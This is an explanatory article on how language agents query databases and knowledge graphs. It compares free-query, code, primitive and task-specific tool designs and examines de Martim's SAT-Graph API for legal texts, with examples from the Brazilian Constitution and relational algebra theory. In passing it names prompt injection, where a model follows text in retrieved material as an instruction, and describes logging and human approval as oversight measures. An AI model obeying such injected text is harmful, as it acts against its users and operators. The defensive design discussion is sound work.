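# Small sets of typed operations as a safety interface between language agents and structured knowledge

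## How language agents get facts from databases and knowledge graphs

A language agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result before choosing the next, until it can answer. Many of the questions people ask agents depend on facts in a structured store, such as a firm's customer database, a country's statute book or an encyclopedic knowledge base. Training gives a model an unreliable memory of public facts and usually no knowledge of private ones, so the agent has to consult the store. The developer decides whether the agent writes its own queries in a database language, runs its own programs or chooses from a short list of operations specified in advance.

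Some designers consider a short list of operations the safest option. They argue that an agent confined to small, typed, documented operations should behave more predictably and be easier for people to check and supervise. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (De Martim, 2025) specifies such a list for legal texts.

### The loop and the tool call

A language model only produces text and "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The application sends the model a question and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each argument. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then makes another call or writes its answer. Everything the agent can call makes up its tool surface.

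Every tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable statement of which arguments it takes and of what type. A tool that looks up one property of one thing might have this one:

```json
{
  "name": "get_values",
  "description": "Return the values of one property of one entity",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "entity":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^Q[0-9]+$" },
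      "property": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^P[0-9]+$" }
    },
    "required": ["entity", "property"]
  }
}
```

With this schema, software can reject a call that passes the word "Mother" where an identifier such as Q483761 belongs, before the call reaches the data. In *Function calling*, OpenAI describes a strict mode that makes the model's calls fit the schema, and advises developers to write schemas that rule out nonsensical calls. For example, `toggle_light(on, off)`, with two yes-or-no arguments, lets the model request a light that is both on and off, which a single argument with two permitted values would prevent.

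The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which agents discover and call tools on a server. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and the current version dates from July 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an agent's software sends a `tools/list` request to get the tools' names and schemas, then runs a tool with a `tools/call` request. The standard doesn't specify what the tools do. Pan and Hou point out in *Agent-First Tool APIs* (2026) that a well-designed tool and a badly designed one look exactly alike at this level. One of the standard's own examples is a tool named `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument has the type "string". Any string passes that check, including a query that reads the wrong table. A reader can therefore infer very little about how much an interface's types rule out from knowing that it is typed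 or uses MCP.

### Tables, graphs and query languages

A relational database stores facts in tables. A table of films might have a row for each film and columns for its identifier, title, year and director. The director column holds a number that identifies a row in a table of people. Queries in SQL, the standard language for such databases, retrieve facts by filtering rows and joining them, which means matching rows that share a value.

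A knowledge graph stores entities and typed relations between them. Wikidata, a free knowledge base which Wikimedia Deutschland operates, is the largest open one according to its operators, with about 119 million entries (heise online, *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*). Each entity has a canonical identifier, which is a single stable ID. The director Bong Joon-ho is Q495980, his 2009 film *Mother* is Q483761, and the relation "director" is P57. Anchoring means finding the identifier for a phrase in ordinary language. It can go wrong when a phrase fits more than one entity, as with *Mother*, which is also the English title of a 2020 film by Tatsushi Omori.

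SPARQL is the query language for graphs that follow the web standard RDF, in which every fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. A query is a set of triples with variables in some positions, and the database returns every way of filling the variables that matches the data, as W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) explains. Cypher is a similar language for graph databases such as Neo4j, and its notation shows the pattern as an arrow between nodes. Both languages are declarative, meaning that the user describes the pattern to find and the database decides how to find it, as Neo4j's *Cypher* explains for its own language.

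### One question, four designs

Suppose a user asks which films the director of *Mother* made after 2010, meaning Bong Joon-ho's *Mother*. The right answer includes *Snowpiercer*, *Okja*, *Parasite* and *Mickey 17*.

**A free-query interface** accepts any query the model writes. Over tables, the model might send this:

```sql
SELECT later.title, later.year
FROM films AS start
JOIN films AS later ON later.director_id = start.director_id
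WHERE start.title = 'Mother' AND later.year > 2010;
```

Over Wikidata it might send this, where P577 is the publication date:

```sparql
SELECT DISTINCT ?film WHERE {
  wd:Q483761 wdt:P57 ?director .
  ?film wdt:P57 ?director ; wdt:P577 ?date .
  FILTER (YEAR(?date) > 2010)
}
```

And in Cypher:

```cypher
MATCH (:Movie {title: 'Mother'})<-[:DIRECTED]-(d:Person)
MATCH (d)-[:DIRECTED]->(later:Movie)
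WHERE later.released > 2010
RETURN DISTINCT later.title
```

A developer writes one tool, and the agent can run any query the language can express. But the model has to know how the data is laid out and get every detail of the query right.

**A code interface** runs any program or shell command the model writes, usually in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the program can reach. OpenAI gives the example of a single tool, `code_exec`, that executes arbitrary Python. For the film question the model might write:

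```python
import csv
films = list(csv.DictReader(open("films.csv")))
ids = {f["director_id"] for f in films
       if f["title"] == "Mother" and f["year"] == "2009"}
for f in films:
    if f["director_id"] in ids and int(f["year"]) > 2010:
        print(f["title"], f["year"])
```

The same tool would equally run a program that overwrote `films.csv`, if the sandbox allowed it.

**A primitive interface** offers only a fixed set of primitives, small typed operations with one documented meaning each, and the agent combines them itself:

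```
1. search_items(text="Mother")
     -> Q483761 (2009 film by Bong Joon-ho), and others
2. get_values(entity="Q483761", property="P57")
     -> Q495980 (Bong Joon-ho)
3. list_triples(property="P57", object="Q495980")
     -> every film with Bong as director
4. get_values(entity=<each film>, property="P577")
     -> a release date for each
```

The sequence of calls is the agent's plan, and the record of the calls with their inputs and outputs is its execution log. In this version, the model has to compare the dates with 2010 itself because no primitive does it, though a designer could add one. A gap in the set can also prevent the agent from answering a question. According to the list in PyPI's *Wikidata MCP*, Wikidata's public MCP server has six small tools for searching and for reading the statements on an entity. Wikidata records a film's director on the film's entry, so an agent can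 easily use these tools to find that Bong directed *Mother*, but they offer no direct way to find all his films. For that step the server has a seventh tool, `execute_sparql`, which accepts any valid query.

**A task-specific tool** answers one kind of question with a query that a developer fixed in advance. The model would call `films_by_same_director(title="Mother", year=2009, after=2010)`, and the server would insert the three values into this:

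```sql
SELECT later.title, later.year
FROM films AS start
JOIN films AS later ON later.director_id = start.director_id
WHERE start.title = :title AND start.year = :year
  AND later.year > :after;
```

This is nearly the same query as in the first design, but a developer wrote, reviewed and tested it once, in advance, and the model only picks the tool and fills in three blanks. Bogliolo (2026), in *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*, recommends this design for routine business questions and would send the rest to an engineer, who adds a new tool. Until then, the agent cannot answer a question that nobody foresaw, such as which cinematographers worked with Bong twice.

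Working systems often mix the designs. The agent in *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026) builds on GRASP, whose functions include listing triples under given constraints, running several kinds of search, and executing any SPARQL query. The small operations help the model write better queries. According to WikidataCon's *Wikidata MCP* (2025), the developers of the Wikidata server also wanted better queries, with fewer invented identifiers and fewer wrong guesses about how Wikidata organises its data. Neither system is a primitive interface in the strict sense, because a set of tools is at least as powerful as the most powerful tool in it.

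### Three senses of "narrow"

People who recommend a narrow interface can mean that it has few tools, that each tool can do little, or that the agent has little authority. Authority here means the data the agent may read and the changes it may make, whichever tool it uses. An interface can have any one of these properties without the others.

An agent with few tools can still have a great deal of power. Anthropic's standard tools for its models include a shell, `bash`, which can run practically any program on the machine. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* offers the company's whole programming interface, more than 2,500 operations, through two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, the second of which runs code that the model writes. According to InfoQ (2026), this cuts the text the model must read beforehand from over 1.17 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to roughly 1,000.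 This reduction is a good reason to have few tools, and OpenAI recommends starting with fewer than 20 functions for the sake of accuracy, but neither reason concerns safety.

A tool is more powerful the more a single call to it can express. A developer can limit this by attaching a grammar to one of OpenAI's free-text tools, so that the model can produce only strings the grammar allows. A grammar that allowed only simple lookups in one table would make a free-query tool close to a primitive.

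An agent's authority comes from its credentials and permissions, which a developer can set without changing the tools. For example, a free-query tool can connect to a read-only view, a selection of rows and columns that the database presents as a table. The agent can then run any query on those rows but can't change them. The tool `delete_customer(id)` has almost no expressive power, but an agent with an administrator's credentials can delete every customer by calling it repeatedly. Pan and Hou's system makes this distinction by checking separately whether a role may use a tool and which objects it may use the tool on. A shop manager's agent may search support tickets, but it sees only those from that shop. Cloudflare warns developers who adopt the two-tool design, "Code execution does not replace authorization". In that design, the model's code runs without direct network access by default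 and receives a function for making requests instead of the credential itself.

Bogliolo notes that even with read-only credentials, a generic SQL tool allows bulk copying of data, queries heavy enough to exhaust the server, and prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction.

Bogliolo compares a single `execute_sql` tool with a set of five business tools. The set is less powerful even though it has more tools. A difference in results could come from the tools' limited power, from the developer's knowledge built into their fixed queries, or from both.

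### What predictability, verifiability and oversight mean in practice

**Predictability** means that the same inputs give the same result. Microsoft's *What is SQL MCP Server?*, a guide to one of the products that connect agents to databases, defines "deterministic" in nearly those words. How predictable a design is depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the call, a free-query tool also does well, since the same SQL on unchanged data returns the same rows. If it is the user's question, no design is fully deterministic, because the model chooses the call and may choose differently next time. The designs differ in how much they leave the model to choose. In Bogliolo's example, a model using raw SQL to find a customer's unpaid invoices must discover the tables, infer the joins and work out how the database represents "unpaid", and it must do so again on every request. Two runs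 can settle on different meanings of "unpaid", whereas a task-specific tool defines the meaning in the server. Predictability can be tested by asking the same question many times over a frozen copy of the data and counting the different answers.

The frozen-data condition matters because volunteers edit Wikidata all the time. De Martim accordingly promises identical results only after anchoring, and only for the same identifier, parameters and graph state.

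**Verifiability** means that software can check a step or a plan. The easiest check is whether a call fits its schema. It is harder to check whether a plan obeys a rule, such as never reading salaries. With primitives, a checker can look for the salary property among the arguments. With SQL, it must parse the query and trace every view and subquery, and with arbitrary code, it must predict what the program will do. None of these checks can establish whether the plan answers the question the user had in mind, because nobody has written that question down in a form a machine can compare with the plan. A fair measure of verifiability is the share of faulty steps that a checker stops before they run.

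**Oversight** means that a person can see, stop or contest what the agent did. Under Model Context Protocol, applications should show the inputs before sending them, log tool use for audit, and keep a human in the loop who can deny a call. "Should" marks a recommendation here, so an application can skip all three and still conform. For risky actions, Pan and Hou require the system to suspend the request, save its parameters and wait for approval. None of these measures depends on the operations being small. A person can approve a forty-line SQL query as easily as a one-line lookup, but whether they will understand it is an open question. One could test this by planting errors in execution logs and counting how many the reviewers find.

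All three benefits depend on how visible errors are. In a loud error, the software rejects the call. Under Model Context Protocol, an unknown tool name, a missing argument or a date in the wrong format produces an error message, and the model can often correct the call and try again. A silent error is a well-formed call that returns a wrong result, and query languages allow many of these. If the arrow in a Cypher query points the wrong way, the database returns nothing, as Neo4j's *What is Cypher?* warns, and the agent may report that no such films exist. In SPARQL, a search for the text "cat" misses an entry labelled as English, because the plain word and the word with its language tag are different values. De Martim worries about silent errors in law, where a query without a date filter returns a law that parliament has since replaced and nothing in the result shows that it was replaced.

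The SQL query for the film question above also contains a silent error. It selects by title alone, so in a database that holds both films called *Mother*, it returns Omori's later work mixed in with Bong's. A primitive interface prevents some of these mistakes because the model no longer writes joins, arrows or language tags, but the agent can still choose the wrong film at the anchoring step. If it picks Omori's *Mother* in call 1, the remaining calls all succeed and accurately list Omori's films instead of Bong's. Bogliolo describes the failures of task-specific tools as bounded, meaning a wrong tool or a missing parameter, but only a missing parameter reliably causes a visible error. The primitive interface does log that call 1 returned several films with the same title, so a reviewer can at least see that the agent had a choice to make.

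## The SAT-Graph API, a specification for legal texts

Hudson de Martim of Brazil's Federal Senate published *Deterministic Legal Agents* in October 2025 and has since revised it. The paper makes the fullest case so far for giving agents primitives instead of a query language. It specifies the SAT-Graph API, a set of typed read operations on a knowledge graph of legislation ("SAT" stands for "structure-aware temporal"). The graph comes from de Martim's earlier design, SAT-Graph RAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them.

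### What text search gets wrong about law

A typical RAG system cuts documents into short chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. It then gives the model the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This works well enough for many collections, but similarity of meaning is a poor guide to which legal text applies.

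Legal texts are hard to search partly because a provision's meaning depends on its place in a hierarchy. A Brazilian article opens with a main clause, the caput, and can have paragraphs, items and subitems below it. Item VI(b) of Article 150 of the Constitution contains the phrase "religious entities and temples of any cult". De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, points out that this phrase alone lays down no rule. A reader needs the clauses above it to learn which public bodies the article binds and what it forbids them to do. A search that returns only the matching chunk omits those clauses.

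An article's wording can also change while its number stays the same. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of Article 219 of the French tax code, which set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. These versions differ by little more than a number, so their embeddings are nearly identical and similarity search can't tell them apart. The code holds 21,040 versions of 3,696 articles, and Article 81 alone has had 94.

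The wording of a provision also does not usually name the act that changed it. Brazil's Constitutional Amendment 26 of 2000 added housing to the social rights in Article 6, but the sentence that lists those rights does not mention the amendment, although official editions add a note. A search for "Amendment 26" will find the amendment but can easily miss the article it changed.

Language models do make these mistakes. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes in which the answer depends on the date. Another language model had generated 697 questions with answers, of which legal experts accepted these 312. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful then, but the law has allowed it since August 2017. On 113 questions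 that called for a superseded version of a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory and 64% with web search. With web search, the models did clearly worse on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour current pages.

### Probability Isolation

De Martim's central principle, Probability Isolation, accepts that a language model's output varies and may be wrong, and limits where this can happen. The model works at three stages, with a core of ordinary software between the second and the last:

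1. **Planning.** The model turns the question into a plan made of primitive calls. If a call doesn't fit the specification, the API can reject it before anything reads the graph.
2. **Anchoring.** The agent looks for the canonical identifier of whatever the user meant. The search returns ranked candidates with scores, and the agent can accept one, keep several or ask the user.
3. **Reading.** Software looks up versions, hierarchy and amending acts by identifier and date. The same inputs on the same state of the graph give the same result.
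4. **Writing.** The model composes an answer from what the calls returned, and may paraphrase it badly or generalise too far.

The reading step involves no guess about meaning, so a wrong answer should be traceable to one of the other steps or to the graph. De Martim doesn't claim that the agent will always choose a good plan, and still wants human review where the stakes are high.

The list leaves out the construction of the graph, where probability can also enter. De Martim (2025), in *Graph RAG for Legal Norms*, suggests splitting statutes into their parts with either a language model or a specialised parser, such as the one from the Brazilian project LexML, and recommends human review in both cases. If a language model misreads a statute and the reviewer doesn't notice, the deterministic core will return the same mistake every time.

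### The data model

The graph borrows an idea from library cataloguing, where *Hamlet* is one work with several texts. Article 6 of the Constitution likewise keeps one identity, and each wording it has had is a separate object attached to it. The API exposes seven types of object:

| Type | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Something with a permanent identity | The caput of Article 6 |
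| Version | The state of an Item during some period | The caput between 2000 and 2010 |
| TextUnit | A piece of text attached to another object | The Portuguese wording of that Version |
| Action | An event that creates or ends Versions | The change that Amendment 26 made to the caput |
| Relation | A typed link between Items or Versions | A statute's citation of Article 6 |
| Theme | A subject heading with broader and narrower headings | Social security |
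| ItemType | A kind of Item and the parts it may contain | Article |

A simplified Version might look like this, with invented identifiers and with the dates of the amendments standing in for the dates on which they took effect:

```json
{
  "id": "art6-caput-v2",
  "itemId": "art6-caput",
  "validityInterval": ["2000-02-14", "2010-02-04"],
  "producedByActionId": "ec26-changes-art6",
  "terminatedByActionId": "ec64-changes-art6"
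}
```

An Action lists the Versions it created, the Versions it ended and the Versions of the amending law that authorised it. Enacting a new provision only creates Versions, a repeal only ends them, and an ordinary amendment does both. With these lists and the two Action identifiers, software can go from any wording to the act behind it, or from an act to everything it changed, without searching any text.

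When an amendment changes a provision, the graph creates new Versions only for that provision and the levels above it. For example, Amendment 114 of 2021 added a paragraph on basic income to Article 6, so the article needs a new Version, but its caput can keep its existing Version. Storing a new copy of the whole Constitution after each amendment would be wasteful and would fill search results with copies of the same unchanged sentence.

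These types are not specific to law. De Martim suggests that the same interface could serve technical standards, engineering specifications or a company's internal policies, which also have stable parts, dated versions and an authority that changes them.

### The operations and their dates

The primitives fall into seven groups:

- **Discovery and search** turns words into candidate identifiers (`resolveItemReference`, `searchTextUnits`).
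- **Temporal resolution** finds versions by date (`getValidVersions`, `getItemVersions`).
- **Structural navigation** moves up and down the hierarchy (`getItemAncestors`, `getItemChildren`).
- **Causality and impact** connects versions with the acts behind them (`getItemHistory`, `getActionsBySource`).
- **Introspection** lists the vocabulary of the graph (`getRootItemTypes`, `getSupportedActionTypes`).
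- **Semantic traversal** follows citations and other cross-references (`getRelations`).
- **Hydration** fetches the full record or text behind an identifier (`getVersionById`, `getVersionTextUnits`).

Discovery and search is the only group of operations that involves guessing. Its results are meant as starting points, not evidence, so an agent that finds a promising passage should look up which Version it belongs to, whether that Version was in force on the relevant date, and what is above it in the hierarchy. The operations that fetch text (hydration) form a separate group because a model can process only a limited amount of text. An agent can list the identifiers of every provision in a long chapter and then fetch the text of only those it needs.

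Three of the signatures are as follows, where a question mark means that the argument is optional:

```
resolveItemReference(referenceText: string, contextId?: ID,
                     at?: date, topK?: int)
    -> list[ResolvedItemCandidate]

getValidVersions(itemId: ID, at?: date, observerTime?: date)
    -> list[Version]

getActionsBySource(sourceWorkId: ID, actionTypes?: list[string],
                   granularity?: string)
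    -> list[Action]
```

`getValidVersions` takes two dates: `at`, the date on which the law should have been in force, and `observerTime`, the date from which the record is viewed. Suppose the official gazette prints a new tax rate of 15% on 1 March, and on 1 June publishes a correction to 12% that applies from the start. A call with `at` set to 1 April returns 12% if `observerTime` is today. If `observerTime` is 15 April, it returns 15%, which is what a taxpayer would have read at the time.

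A law can also be valid before it takes effect, since many laws have a waiting period after publication. Each version therefore has a second interval for when it applies, and `getApplicableVersions` searches by that interval.

The function returns a list because several Versions can be valid at once, such as the text of a statute and a binding interpretation of it. De Martim leaves the agent to decide which of them governs the answer. The model therefore has to make a legal judgement partway through a process that was supposed to run without it.

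The SAT-Graph API has many operations, but its primitives can only read, which is the clearest sense in which the interface is narrow. *Deterministic Legal Agents* lists 20 primitives in its table of groups and names 11 more in the text. The full specification, a machine-readable file in the project's repository, adds endpoints for batch retrieval, convenience and administration. Even the core set is larger than OpenAI recommends, since its advice is to start with fewer than 20 functions. Most of the operations can do little individually, but some are more powerful. For example, `searchTextUnits` has ten optional arguments, including a general metadata filter, and begins to resemble a small query language. To keep the agent's access read-only, whoever deploys the API has to withhold any administrative endpoints that can write.

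### Article 6 on 20 May 2001

De Martim's first worked example asks for the wording of the caput of Article 6 on 20 May 2001. The agent needs three calls, shown here with the same invented identifiers:

```
1. resolveItemReference(
       referenceText="Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution")
     -> scored candidates; the agent picks art6-caput
2. getValidVersions(itemId="art6-caput", at="2001-05-20")
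     -> art6-caput-v2
3. getVersionTextUnits(versionId="art6-caput-v2",
       language="pt-BR", aspect="canonical")
     -> "São direitos sociais a educação, a saúde, o trabalho, a moradia..."
```

The argument `aspect="canonical"` selects the official text, since a Version can also have summaries attached. The right answer is easy to check because a document from Brazil's Senado Federal quotes Article 6 as Amendment 26 worded it. In that wording, the social rights were education, health, work, housing, leisure, security, social insurance, the protection of mothers and children, and help for the destitute.

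If the user then asks where the right to housing (*moradia*) came from, the agent can follow the identifiers in the Version it already has:

```
4. getActionById(actionId="ec26-changes-art6")
     -> the Version of the amending clause that authorised the change
5. getVersionById(versionId=<that Version>)
     -> the Item it belongs to
6. getItemAncestors(itemId=<that Item>)
     -> ... up to Constitutional Amendment 26 of 14 February 2000
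```

De Martim's second example is a little harder, because the user asks how the text changed when housing was added without saying when that happened. The agent fetches every Version of the caput with `getItemVersions`, reads their texts in order and stops at the first one that contains "moradia". It then compares this text with the previous one and finds that the amendment added only the words "a moradia" to the sentence. De Martim calls this a deterministic comparison of strings, but none of the primitives in the paper compares two texts, so either the developer adds a tool for it or the language model compares the texts by reading them.

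The agent can also query the graph in the other direction to find everything an amendment changed, which keyword search cannot do reliably. For Amendment 26, it passes the amendment's identifier to `getActionsBySource`, then fetches the Versions that the returned Actions created or ended.

With a free-query interface, the model would have to express the date condition itself. Suppose it forgets, and writes this:

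```sql
SELECT v.text
FROM versions AS v
JOIN items AS i ON i.id = v.item_id
WHERE i.label = 'Constitution, Article 6, caput'
ORDER BY v.valid_from DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query runs and returns one row, the newest wording. As quoted by the Brazilian study site Trilhante, that wording includes food, added by Amendment 64 in 2010, and transport, added by Amendment 90 in 2015. The agent would tell the user that Brazilians had a constitutional right to food in 2001, almost nine years too early. Nothing in the result would suggest a mistake, and this kind of silent error worries de Martim most.

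But the primitive interface permits the same error. In `getValidVersions`, `at` is optional and defaults to the current time. A model that omits it in call 2 makes a valid call and gets the current text, which includes food and transport. The error is easier to catch than in SQL, because a checker only has to look for one missing argument. De Martim suggests that a system could reject plans without the necessary dates. Making `at` compulsory would be simpler, and a call that omitted it would then fail instead of returning the wrong text.

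The default also weakens the guarantee that identical calls return identical results. A call without a date can return a different text after an amendment takes effect, so the execution log has to record the date the server filled in.

### Four reasons to withhold the query language

De Martim gives four reasons for not letting the agent write SQL, SPARQL or Cypher.

According to a 2023 paper on generating SQL, models make mistakes in queries, especially when the query needs date filters or has to climb a hierarchy by repeating a join. Models have improved a great deal since then, and later sections cover experiments on how often they still fail. Primitives prevent some of these mistakes, such as wrong joins, because the model no longer writes the joins itself. As the Article 6 example shows, they don't automatically prevent the model from leaving out the date.

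The next reason is that rules about legal time are complicated, so a developer should write them once on the server rather than have the model reconstruct them for every question. This seems the most convincing of the four reasons, and there is good evidence for part of it. Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions about the French tax code. A typical question asks for an obscure threshold in a given year, and an answer counts only if it names the right article and the exact figure. The models averaged 3.0% from memory and 2.7% when given the current text of the right article. The second score was almost certain to be low, because the researchers had kept questions whose answer no longer appears in the current text. When software found the five most likely articles and selected the version of each that applied on the date in question, the average rose to 98.3%.

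The selection step in that system does much the same job as `getValidVersions`. The remaining failures came mostly from finding the wrong articles, which fits de Martim's view that the uncertainty lies in anchoring and that the lookup by date is reliable afterwards. But the French system has no knowledge graph, ontology or agent that composes calls. Prior and colleagues got similar though smaller benefits in Germany from an even simpler method, which extracted the date from the question with a text pattern and excluded every version not in force on that date. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 81% of the 113 questions with one form of this method, compared with 35% from memory, but DeepSeek v3.2 only improved from 37% to 44%.

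So software should handle the dates, but that doesn't mean the agent needs an interface of primitives. A developer could write a database function that returns the text of a provision on a given date and let the model call it from SQL. The case for the graph rests more on questions that aren't in the French benchmark, such as which act changed a provision and what else that act changed. Each question in the benchmark concerns one value on one date, and 84% of them mention the article number.

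De Martim's third reason comes from ordinary software design. If the agent never sees how the data is stored, the operator can reorganise the database without rewriting the agent's instructions. This mainly makes maintenance easier, and stable database views would provide much of the same benefit. The agent also still has to learn which names a particular graph uses for its document types and events. It can't guess them, which is why the introspection group exists.

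The last reason is security, since an allowlist of typed, read-only operations reduces what a prompt injection can make the agent do. A read-only database account would also stop an injected instruction from changing anything, and in either design the model still reads whatever text the query returns.

*From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) suggests a fifth reason to use dedicated tools. It describes an agent that finds the causes of incidents in IT services by using five typed tools on a graph. The stated advantage of dedicated tools is that each call stays within one kind of relation, so a checker can judge each step separately, whereas a SPARQL query may combine several kinds. Software can also use the log to detect when the agent makes up an identifier that no call returned, though this check would also work on logged SPARQL results.

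### Where each error shows

De Martim argues that the design makes errors easier to locate, and classifies them by the stage at which they arise. The Article 6 question can go wrong in at least five ways:

| Error | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The model invents an operation called `getTextOn` | The API rejects it |
| Wrong anchor | The agent picks Article 6 of the Constitution's transitional provisions, which have their own numbering | The list of candidates and scores in call 1 |
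| Valid but inadequate plan | The agent never checks whether a court had reinterpreted the article | The sequence of calls, if the reviewer knows what is missing |
| Faulty graph | Amendment 26 was never entered | Nowhere in the log |
| Loose paraphrase | The answer states that the government had to give everyone a home | A comparison of the answer with the text from call 3 |

On its own, the API stops only malformed calls. To catch wrong anchors, a system can ask a person to confirm whenever the score is low or two candidates are close. This helps with obviously ambiguous references, but a model can also choose the wrong anchor with high confidence.

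An inadequate plan is harder to spot because every call in it is correct, so a missing step leaves no failed call in the log. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim discusses how Brazilian courts reversed the rule they applied on the presumption of innocence although the text stayed the same. An agent that retrieves only the text for a given date will quote it perfectly but may still misstate the law. To avoid this, the plan also needs a search for binding interpretations and another for any decision that superseded them.

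De Martim now takes this problem more seriously than the API's design suggests. The API lets the agent combine primitives as the question requires, but De Martim warns in the 2026 paper that a model can use valid tools in the wrong order, or leave some out, and produce something "plausible, fluent, and legally wrong". The recommended safeguards are fixed sequences for common tasks, software that checks for required steps, or planners with a restricted choice of plans. These would probably help, but a fixed sequence for finding the law on a given date is close to a task-specific tool. Each sequence a developer adds leaves less for the agent to compose, which reduces the flexibility that was the main advantage of primitives over task-specific tools.

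A faulty graph is the worst case for an auditor because the log looks normal even when the answer is wrong. If nobody had entered Amendment 26, call 2 would always return the 1988 wording with a plausible validity interval. Questions about a whole subject are especially vulnerable to such errors. In one of de Martim's examples, the agent is asked how all provisions on digital security have changed since 2000. It expands a Theme, collects the Items attached to it and lists the Actions that affected them. If the curators neither attached a relevant provision to that Theme nor placed it under a provision that has it, the answer will omit it without any sign of a gap.

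Legal experts have to keep the graph correct by mapping each document onto the data model and updating the graph with every amendment, ruling and correction. Even they can't always be certain, because a new law sometimes displaces an old one simply by contradicting it, and lawyers may disagree about whether it has. De Martim thinks a system should report such cases as open questions until some authority settles them. De Martim also accepts that the design makes curators responsible for errors that users would otherwise have to catch.

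The design has an advantage when the graph contains nothing relevant. A similarity search returns the closest passages even if none of them answers the question, and a model may base a fluent answer on them. A lookup by identifier and date can return nothing, so the agent can report that the graph has no version for that date.

A model can still paraphrase the law loosely, however good the retrieval is. When Prior and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the date filter and a table of contents to choose from, it reached the right outcome on 81% of the single-provision questions, but its legal reasoning earned full marks on only 49%. Another language model gave the marks, and its scores agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers. Retrieving the wrong sections probably caused some of these failures, but others came from how the model used the right sections, and no retrieval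 interface can fix those.

An execution log therefore helps most when its reader knows what to look for. Software can check for invented identifiers or a missing date, but only a person who knows the law is likely to notice that the agent should have looked for a court ruling.

### A specification without measurements

De Martim presents the API as a formal specification and reports no experiments with it. The worked examples are plans written by hand to show how the primitives fit together, so they aren't evidence of how often a model would produce such a plan. De Martim calls for a benchmark based on the Brazilian Constitution or another heavily amended text, with the correct calls and versions recorded for each question. Researchers could then score the steps and the answer separately and measure speed.

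*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* adds six types of task that such a benchmark should include, such as listing every provision below a given article and reconstructing the chain of acts behind a current text. It reports no results either. De Martim describes the earlier work as an "existence proof" that the parts of the design can be implemented together, which is a much weaker claim than that agents perform better with it. The underlying graph has been tested little more than the API, and Cymbler and colleagues describe its evaluation as a qualitative case study on the Brazilian Constitution. No one seems to have independently implemented or evaluated the API.

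The most useful experiment would give the same model access to the same graph, once through the primitives and once through SQL with a ready-made function for looking up text by date. If the model still gave fewer wrong answers with the primitives, or if reviewers found a larger share of the errors in the primitives' logs, date handling alone could not explain the difference.

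## What a small set of operations can express, and what can be proved about it

De Martim specifies more than 20 primitives but doesn't prove that they can answer every question a lawyer might ask, or that plans made from them are easier to check than queries. Database theorists have worked on both problems since the 1970s. They found very small sets of operations that can express almost any ordinary query, but plans made from such a powerful set are as hard to check as queries.

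### Six operators that amount to a query language

Edgar Codd, the IBM researcher who proposed the relational database in 1970, also worked out how few operations one needs to query it. Codd's relational algebra takes tables as input and returns tables. In its usual modern form it has six operators:

- **Selection** keeps the rows that meet a condition.
- **Projection** keeps some of the columns.
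- **Product** pairs every row of one table with every row of another.
- **Union** merges the rows of two tables.
- **Difference** removes from one table the rows that also appear in another.
- **Renaming** changes the names of columns.

A join is a product followed by a selection, so the question about Bong Joon-ho's later films takes only a few steps:

```
A := select title = 'Mother' and year = 2009 from films
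B := select year > 2010 from films
C := pair every row of A with every row of B
D := select A.director_id = B.director_id from C
return the column B.title of D
```

In *Relational Completeness of Data Base Sublanguages* (1972), Codd called a language relationally complete if it can express every query that first-order logic can, which is roughly any condition on the tables built from "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every". The algebra is complete in this sense. More exactly, as Benedikt explains in *Interpolation and Query Rewriting* (2026), the algebra is as expressive as the safe formulas, which are those with finitely many answers on any finite database. The condition "x is not a film" isn't safe, because infinitely many things are not films.

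An agent with six tools, one for each basic operator of relational algebra, could run nearly any query it could have written in basic SQL, because the output of each tool can be the input of the next. Even though each tool would be simple and well documented, the set would barely restrict what the agent could query.

Relational algebra also lacks some operations that are needed in practice. It has no operator for counting or sorting, and no single expression can follow a chain of unknown length. It therefore can't express De Martim's `getItemAncestors`, which climbs from a clause to the top of a law through any number of levels. SQL added features for counting, sorting and following such chains. So a designer can't just copy Codd's list, and has to start from the questions users will ask.

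### When a lookup works in only one direction

Most primitives are much weaker than the operators of relational algebra because the caller has to supply certain arguments. *Answering Queries Using Templates with Binding Patterns* (Rajaraman, Sagiv and Ullman, 1995) studies data sources of this kind. A binding pattern marks which arguments the caller must supply. Benedikt uses "access method" for a lookup on one table with a fixed set of required inputs.

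One of Benedikt's examples is a university web form that returns the record of a faculty member, given an employee ID. A user asks for the IDs of all faculty named Smith, and the agent knows the name but no IDs. A short proof shows that no plan can answer this:

1. Imagine two databases. One contains a single faculty member, a Smith whose ID the agent doesn't know. The other is empty.
2. Whatever the agent enters into the form, both databases return nothing.
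3. Every plan therefore gives the same answer on both. But the right answers differ, since the first database contains a Smith and the second doesn't.

A better model or a longer plan wouldn't help. The same argument applies to an agent that can look up a film's director but can't list the films a person directed.

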